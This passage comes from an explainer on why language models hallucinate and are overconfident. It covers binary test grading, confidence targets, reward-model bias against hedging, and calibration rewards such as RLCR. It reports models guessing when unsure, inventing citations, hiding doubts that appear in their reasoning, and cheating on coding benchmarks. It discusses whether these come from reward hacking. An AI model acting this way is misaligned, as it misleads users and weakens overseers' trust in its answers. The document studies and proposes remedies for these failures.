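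Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP", not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled out the word and counted one D.

### Binary grading makes guessing the best strategy

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of tests works against this. Under binary grading, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. It takes two lines to prove that abstaining is never the best choice:

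1. Abstaining always scores 0, while an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average.
2. One of the finitely many possible answers must be right, so the likeliest has p above 0 and beats abstaining.

Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than not answering whenever the search fails.

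OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. Its older model o4-mini got 24% right and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests in June 2025 to see how common binary grading is. They took eight from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

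| Test | Task | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions for a text | Automatic check | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Model scores response from 1 to 10 | Partial |
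| BBH | 23 difficult tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | Software tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | Multiple choice or match | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks used binary grading. WildBench was the exception, but its scale may also favour guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

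Some less prominent tests do reward abstention. The wider HELM collection includes a bias test in which "I don't know" is often the right answer, for example when a question asks which of two people committed a crime and gives only their religions. Kalai and colleagues don't regard the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam as a measure of hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and always reported 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but users would still see only false answers.

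### Explicit confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each test question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If the model's chance of being right is c, its average score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

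This is positive only when c is greater than t, so answering improves the average score only when confidence is above the target. The table gives the penalty for a wrong answer at three targets and the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score at 60% confidence | Score at 80% confidence | Score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
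| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The September 2025 text lists the penalty for a wrong answer as 2 when the confidence target is 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds. A target of 0 is equivalent to ordinary binary grading.

If SimpleQA gave one point for each right answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 (22 − 26) and o4-mini would score −51 (24 − 75), on a scale where 100 means every answer is right. If it subtracted three points for each wrong answer, they would score −56 and −201. gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher under both penalties, although o4-mini has the higher accuracy. The models might have answered differently if a prompt had stated the penalty.

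School and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted points for wrong answers. Many researchers have also built separate hallucination tests that do this. Kalai and colleagues want penalties in the main tests that developers already use, because one more specialised test would have little influence while many others reward guessing. They also want each test to state its confidence target, the level below which a model should decline to answer. Without a stated target, a large penalty favours cautious models and a small one favours bold models, so the choice of penalty partly decides which model scores best. When the target is stated, a single model can adapt to it and do best at every target. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala calls this ability behavioural calibration. It requires a model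 to decline whenever its confidence is below the target, but not to state that confidence.

### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Current models may not adjust how often they answer just because a prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only above 91% confidence, and with a penalty of 100 only above 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models kept answering almost every question even at the highest penalties. Their average stated confidence at penalties of 10 or more ranged from 51% to 94%, depending on the model, so by their own estimates many of these answers could be expected to lower their scores. Adding an instruction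 to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the rule themselves, withdrawing any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. This improved every model's result. After adjustment for the size of the penalty, the average score of the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from −0.610 to −0.033. But all ten scores remained below 0, the score a model could get by declining every question. Too many wrong answers still passed the threshold because the models had stated such high confidence in them.

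*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o uses something like confidence when it decides whether to abstain. It abstained more often when a measure of confidence based on token probabilities was lower, and about half the time when that measure was 77%. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a model can have its own threshold for abstaining and still not adjust it when the penalty for wrong answers changes. The two studies also used different models and measures of confidence.

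Training can teach a model to move its threshold, although an early attempt failed. Wu and colleagues gave a model a different target in each prompt and used the matching penalty as the reward in reinforcement learning, but the model's rate of wrong answers barely changed with the target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the arithmetic of the training method. The method samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

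Suppose that two of eight responses are right and six are wrong, and that a right answer earns 1 point. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so a right answer gets a scaled reward of 1.5 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.73. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the average is −6.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so a right answer gets 7.5 ÷ 4.33, which is also about 1.73. Wrong answers get about −0.58 in both cases. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so the model can no longer learn from the reward which target applies. Groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of this information, but such groups were rare.

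He and colleagues removed the division. Penalties at high targets then dominated training, so the researchers gradually scaled down both rewards and penalties at those targets, which leaves the break-even confidence unchanged. They trained a small Qwen3 model this way and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore learn to follow different targets, but at the 0.9 target its average accuracy was still about 9 percentage points below the target.

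### Whether test scores explain the guessing

The proof about binary grading shows the best strategy for a test-taker, but it doesn't show that models guess because developers want high scores. OpenAI claims that accuracy-based leaderboards motivate developers to build models that guess, but acknowledges that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers do care about these tests. Google reported results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam in its Gemini 2.5 Pro report, and OpenAI has published results for all three.

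But OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scored slightly lower on SimpleQA than its older model and made far fewer errors. Current models also differ widely in how often they abstain, which is further evidence that developers who face the same public tests can make different choices. Binary grading influences models more directly when it is used as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training that rewards only correct answers can favour guessing even if a developer ignores the leaderboards.

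The argument also explains guessing better than confident wording. "Probably 10 September, but I'm not sure" is a guess, and a grader who checks only the date would give it full credit if the date were right. Binary grading penalises a model for withholding an answer, but not necessarily for expressing doubt about the answer it gives.

Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes of hallucination. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that they don't separate the two empirically. Naboulsi tried to do so with 900 questions on law, science and medicine, some with well-known sources, some with real but obscure ones, and some with no correct source. A model that invents citations only because it can't recall a real one should behave similarly on the obscure and unanswerable questions. If it invents them because training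 rewards answers that look well supported, it should behave differently on the two types, because the honest answers to them differ.

Across twelve open models, the fabrication rate was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. However, Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions that most encouraged it, and it did not. He concludes that reward might be the cause, but that instruction-following could produce the same results, since a model trained to do as users ask will supply citations on request. He did not change the reward during training, which would be necessary to distinguish between the two explanations.

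There is little sign yet that the main tests have adopted confidence targets. The main result for Humanity's Last Exam is still accuracy. AA-Omniscience, which appeared two months after the paper by Kalai and colleagues, has scoring equivalent to a target of 0.5, but it is a new test, and they proposed changing the established ones. Naboulsi reports a different change: in August 2026, Artificial Analysis began giving zero to coding attempts it found to be cheating, for example by copying a solution from the web. This removes the gain from cheating, but a model that honestly reports failure presumably gets zero too.

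### Ambiguous questions

Kalai and colleagues exclude ambiguity from their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The theory doesn't count this as an error because it defines errors by the prompt and response alone. They suggest that a later version could include "hidden context", which the model doesn't see but a grader can use.

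Binary grading still affects how models handle ambiguous questions, because it gives no credit for asking for clarification. In the *MasterChef Junior* example, if each user's grader accepts only the date that user wants, a model that always gives the American date scores 0.6 on average. A model that asks a clarifying question scores 0 if the test ends after one response.

Confidence targets would not fully solve this problem. At a target of 0.75, the model should decline to give the American date, because it assigns only a 60% probability to that being the date the user wants. But "I don't know" would be misleading, because the model can provide both dates and the only uncertainty is which programme the user means. To reward a useful response, the test would have to give credit for a clarifying question or an answer that covers both programmes.

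## How training on preferences rewards sounding sure

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining but became less so in the later stages of training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF can harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. The result doesn't show which of those stages made calibration worse.

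In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the same comparison on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and measured confidence by the token probability of each option. They also tested the further-trained models with and without the chat format, which labels the user's message and the assistant's reply. The table gives averages over the six models.

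| Version of the model | Answers right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Further-trained model, plain text prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Further-trained model, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Most of the harm to calibration came from the training, but the chat format added to it. In another test, the researchers put the same answer either in the assistant's reply or in the user's message and asked the model how likely it was to be right. The stated percentage averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's reply, a difference that can't reflect knowledge. A possible remedy is to show the model its own answer as if the user had written it, which lowered ECE for stated percentages by 0.18 on average.

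### Why calibration fades after pretraining

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining removes miscalibration because doing so lowers the loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends a similar argument to the meaning of whole answers. The extension holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of the argument and support the rest with experiments. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned in writing first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated.

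Preference training optimizes a reward instead of the pretraining loss, so nothing in it corrects a gap between confidence and accuracy. This explains why calibration may get worse, but not why models become overconfident rather than underconfident.

Part of the reason is how preference training changes probabilities. In theory, the best trade-off between the reward and the usual penalty for changing too much from the original model is

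new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, A's reward is higher by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The odds in favour of A are then multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 92%. A may have earned the extra reward only by being better written, in which case its chance of being right is still 60%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that blames overconfidence on a similar effect, called "preference collapse", in which a model comes to ignore alternative answers that may be correct.

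### Stated confidence before and after preference training

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied stated confidence instead. They compared two open models before and after preference training. One was a version of Llama 3 8B trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm RLHF typically uses. The other was Tulu 2 7B, trained with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which adjusts the model directly on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The models answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards. The researchers found the same pattern on five other datasets.

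Higher ratings did not always mean a higher ECE. Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse, but in their main results for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, the changes were small and went in both directions. Llama's ECE fell because PPO also made the model more accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its accuracy with written reasoning rose from 55% to 74%, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. At those accuracies, a model that always claimed full confidence would have had an ECE of 0.45 before PPO and 0.26 after, so Llama was almost always certain both times.

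### Reward models give confident responses higher scores

To train a reward model, developers usually convert the scores it gives two responses, R(A) and R(B), into the chance that a person prefers response A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance. Training raises the probability the reward model gives to the choices people made. If the chosen responses have some feature of wording more often than the rejected ones, the model can learn to give higher scores for that feature, whether or not it makes a response better.

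Leng and colleagues tested whether stated confidence is such a feature. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test for reward models that labels one response in each pair as better. They added a random confidence rating, such as "Confidence: 2", to the end of each response. The ratings were either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the high rating above the other, even if the response was the worse one in its pair. When the better response had a low rating and the worse one had a high rating, the reward models picked the worse response far more often than they did without ratings.

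Every reward model tested had the bias, though its strength varied. Removing the instructions that explained the rating scale weakened the bias but did not eliminate it. Because the copies were otherwise identical, differences in length, tone or correctness can't explain the result.

### Where the bias comes from

Preference data rarely contain numerical confidence ratings, so reward models probably learn the bias toward sounding sure from ordinary wording. To look for its origin there, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, first compared three GPT-3 models: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. The first two used more hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe") than emphatic phrases ("I'm 100% certain"), while the RLHF model used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Llama 2 base models and their chat versions differed in the same way.

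They then tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They paired questions about capital cities with 30 common ways to begin an answer, such as "I think it's", and averaged the scores for each style.

| Style of the opening | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain ("It's...") | 4.03 |
| Emphatic ("I'm certain it's...") | 0.82 |
| Hedged ("I think it's...") | −1.86 |

The plain opening scores 5.89 points higher than the hedged one, which by the formula above corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a person prefers the plain one. A person would prefer even the emphatic opening to the hedged one 94% of the time.

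The human judgements behind this reward model were far less lopsided. In its four training datasets, 4.47% of preferred responses contained a hedge, compared with 5.02% of rejected ones. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of preferred responses and 2.95% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain responses 9% more often than emphatic ones. Raters therefore disfavoured hedging but did not favour emphasis. They liked plain statements best, and readers rely on these about as much as on emphatic ones.

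If there are as many preferred responses as rejected ones, these percentages mean that people preferred about 47% of the responses containing a hedge. The reward model seems to have turned this slight disadvantage into a very large one. The comparison is rough, because the test used only the opening words of an answer, and the score of a full response also depends on its other qualities.

The data also don't prove that raters disliked hedging itself, because the hedged responses may have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues had nine chat models answer exam questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. If the responses that raters judged followed a similar pattern, raters who cared only about correctness would reject hedged responses more often. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise hedging, even when the answer is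 right.

### Right answers that lose points for hedging

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this on five open reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They used questions with known answers and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. Ideally, a reward model that knows the subject would score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer.

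All five reward models usually scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged the right answer and left the wrong one plain, the models picked the right answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The table shows this drop for each model, before and after the researchers' correction.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost through hedging, in points | Loss after the correction |
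|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The OpenAssistant model, the oldest of the five and the one that Zhou and colleagues had tested, lost the least accuracy, but it had little to lose because it picked the right answer only about half the time to begin with. The bias persists in better reward models. Skywork Llama 8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a right answer with hedging above a wrong answer without it on only 26.5% of maths questions.

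The correction works inside the reward model. Before it calculates a score, a reward model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for the same answers without the hedge, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling, the result is a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every response before scoring it:

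corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how much of the hedging direction a response contains. Before the correction, Skywork Llama 8B scored the plain version of a right answer on MMLU above the hedged version almost every time, whether or not it could identify the right answer. After the correction, it favoured the plain version on 65% of the questions where it had ranked the answers correctly and 34% of those where it had not, so the correction did not simply make it favour hedges. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected reward models, so their results don't show how much the correction would change an assistant's wording.

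### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues did train assistants, using two repairs of their own. In PPO-M, they changed the reward model before starting PPO. They took pairs of responses from 12 preference datasets and, where quality scores were available, kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. If both responses to a maths problem reached the same answer, for example, teaching the reward model to favour low confidence on one of them would be a mistake. They made two copies of each response, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating, and trained the reward model further to minimise this loss:

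loss = −log σ(R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The first term is small when a high rating raises the preferred response's score, and the second is small when a high rating lowers the rejected response's score.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a high confidence rating on any response. The score difference is then 1 in the first term, giving a loss of −log(0.73), or 0.31. In the second term, which covers the rejected response, the difference is −1 and the loss is −log(0.27), or 1.31. The second term contributes most of the loss, and its gradient with respect to the scores is about 2.7 times as large. Training therefore mainly teaches the reward model to stop adding points for confidence on rejected responses.

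This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, but it uses preference as a substitute for correctness. A well-written wrong answer that people liked would therefore train the reward model to favour high confidence in that answer.

### PPO-C: adjusting the reward

PPO-C keeps the original reward model and changes the reward during training. First, a program removes the confidence rating from the response, and the reward model scores what remains. This score, r̂, can't be affected by the rating. The program also keeps a running average of past scores, Δ, which it updates after each batch of responses:

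new Δ = 0.1 × average score of the batch + 0.9 × old Δ

It then calculates the final reward from the score, the running average and the stated confidence, s, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

reward = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average was 1.0 and the latest batch averages 2.0. The new average is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. A response that scores 3.1 is 2 points above this average. If the model rated its confidence at 9 out of 10, the reward is 3.1 + 2 × 2 × 0.4 = 4.7. The table compares this response with one that scores 0.1, which is 1 point below the average.

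| Score without the rating | Reward at confidence 9 | Reward at confidence 5 | Reward at confidence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

High confidence raises the reward for a good response and lowers it for a bad one. For any given response, the reward changes linearly with confidence, so the highest reward is always at one end of the scale, never at a moderate rating. A model that expects an above-average score does best by reporting 10, even if it is only slightly more likely than not to be right. Under the Brier score, a model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

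### What the repairs changed

For both repairs, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence rating. Leng and colleagues also ran a control that used the same prompts with the original reward model, to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the repairs. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, where the models answered without written reasoning.

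| Training | Answers right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| Control: rating prompts, original reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

The control model, trained with the biased reward model, had an ECE of 0.222. At its accuracy of 77.5%, always claiming full confidence would have given an ECE of 0.225. Its AUROC was close to 0.5, so its confidence ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M used the same prompts and algorithm and differed only in its reward model, so its much lower ECE is good evidence that the bias in the control's reward model causes part of the overconfidence.

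On GSM8K with written reasoning, PPO-M's ECE was 6.44 percentage points lower than the control's, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher, at 77.0%. PPO-C reduced ECE further, to 0.155, with an accuracy of 76.4%. Without written reasoning, the models solved only about a tenth of the problems, and the two methods did little to reduce ECE, which was 0.80 even with PPO-C.

The repairs also didn't make the ratings much more informative. Without written reasoning, the repaired Llama models had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.61 on all six datasets. Much of the improvement in ECE seems to come from lower ratings overall. On one dataset, the model's most common rating was 10 after ordinary PPO and 9 after PPO-M.

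A version of PPO-M for DPO did make the ratings more informative. On GSM8K with written reasoning, it lowered a Mistral 7B model's ECE from 0.42 to 0.19 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72. The gains were smaller on some other datasets, but this result suggests that preference training can make a model's ratings better at separating its good answers from its bad ones, as well as lower its stated confidence.

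The repairs had little effect on general quality. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, ordinary PPO got 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. Strengthening the PPO-C adjustment improved calibration but slightly lowered instruction-following scores. Using both together worked worse than using either repair alone.

### Larger and commercial models

These experiments show that reward models can cause stated overconfidence in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But preference training can't be the only cause. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models to state their confidence as a percentage, the expected calibration error (ECE) was already between 0.17 and 0.52. For the further-trained versions in chat format, it was between 0.41 and 0.71. These figures are high partly because the models had to rate all four options for each question, three of which were wrong. Even so,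 a model with well-calibrated token probabilities can be bad at stating its confidence before any preference training.

Less is known about commercial models, because outsiders generally can't test their base versions or reward models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an expected calibration error of 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reduced this to 7.0% by using the confidence of a small open base model, Gemma 3 12B, as a guide, without needing the right answers. This is consistent with later training having damaged GPT-4o's calibration, but it doesn't show that preference training was responsible.

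Commercial developers may also have changed their preference data since these studies. They could train raters to accept justified hedges, or add examples where the hedged response is better, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. These changes would not necessarily help with ambiguous questions, because people usually judge single responses and don't see whether a clarifying question would have led to a better answer later. When developers of reasoning models skip preference training, any remaining overconfidence must come from another stage.

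## How rewarding only correct answers affects confidence, and what calibration rewards change

Even developers who skip preference training usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, which gives models the same incentive to guess as binary grading. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this, makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question it can't answer: one lucky guess, five wrong guesses and two that say "I don't know". The lucky guess earns 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average reward is 0.125. The lucky guess is 0.875 above the average, and the two abstentions are 0.125 below it, like the wrong guesses. If every guess is wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. An abstention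 never scores above average, so training never directly makes it more likely.

When only correct answers are rewarded, a right answer earns 1 whether the model says it is 30% or 95% sure, so the reward neither encourages high stated confidence nor corrects it. Training does change token probabilities, however. If a model gets a training question right 60% of the time, repeated rewards push that share toward 100%, and the added confidence is justified for that question. But the model may also become more confident on questions where its most likely answer is wrong. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO-style training worsened calibration in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and attributes this to updates that don't push toward better calibration.

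### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. Others depend on personal opinion, lack necessary information or leave the user's intent unclear. For example, a question about how much of a drug to give a dog specifies 5 mg per kg but not the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable questions by deleting the background from maths and science problems. They counted any response that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, including a clarifying question. A model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

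Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the other was s1.1, a version of Qwen 2.5 32B. Both learned to reason by imitating examples, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of a correctness reward.

Better evidence of the reward's effect comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On most categories of question, abstention improved after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then got worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Questions with missing information were an exception, because abstention on those had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The results were similar for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions.

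Longer reasoning didn't reliably make models abstain more. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out.

To examine this gap more closely, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models maths problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to answer "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs abstained on 17% to 37% of the problems, Qwen3-8B on 47% and Qwen3-14B on 54%. When models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing detail and calculated an answer from it, or kept returning to the same difficulty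 until they ran out of tokens.

The researchers then interrupted the reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept repeating its reasoning, it abstained correctly at one of these interruptions. A method that detected signs that a model had recognized a problem as unsolvable, and then prompted it to act on them, raised the weakest model's abstention rate from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one point. The models had often recognized that a problem was unsolvable, so their failure to abstain wasn't simply a failure to understand the question.

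Newer models show the same pattern, with some variation. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched on and off. Without access to documents, the model declined 45.0% of unanswerable questions when it answered directly and 6.7% when it reasoned first.

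The most recent commercial models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right option was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the right option with a wrong one should have made abstention the only good response, but it raised abstention rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The increases may have been small partly because the questions were hard, since a model that can't identify the right answer can't detect that it is missing. As with earlier commercial models, the results don't show which stage of training is responsible.

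### RLCR: paying for accuracy and honest confidence

A developer could keep the correctness reward and add a penalty for misreported confidence. Damani and colleagues did this in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a probability, q, that the answer is right. Its reward is the usual 1 or 0 minus the Brier score:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

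A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term in the last form penalizes any difference between q and p, so the model does best by reporting q = p, which earns p². The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

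| Reported confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

Correctness-only training would pay 0.3 on average in every row.

The other half of the proof shows that the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but it earns 0, which is less than p² whenever the model has any chance of being right.

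### Why an unbounded score can reward wrong answers

The proof doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score adds ln(q) to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. It also favours honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. With this score, honest reporting earns

p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, that is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up whenever its chance of success is below about 65%.

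In their proof, Damani and colleagues compare the calibration penalties for a right answer and a wrong one at the same honest confidence, p. The correctness reward must be at least as large as the penalty for the right answer minus the penalty for the wrong one. With the Brier score, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is enough. With the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward is large enough.

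They confirmed this in a simple prediction game. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, or give up by entering −1 with 0% confidence. Trained with the logarithmic score, it gave up almost every time and had perfect calibration but 0% accuracy. Trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, the logarithmic version didn't have this problem. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

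In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues did find the collapse on ordinary datasets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, which makes questions harder if the removed paragraphs were relevant.

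| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

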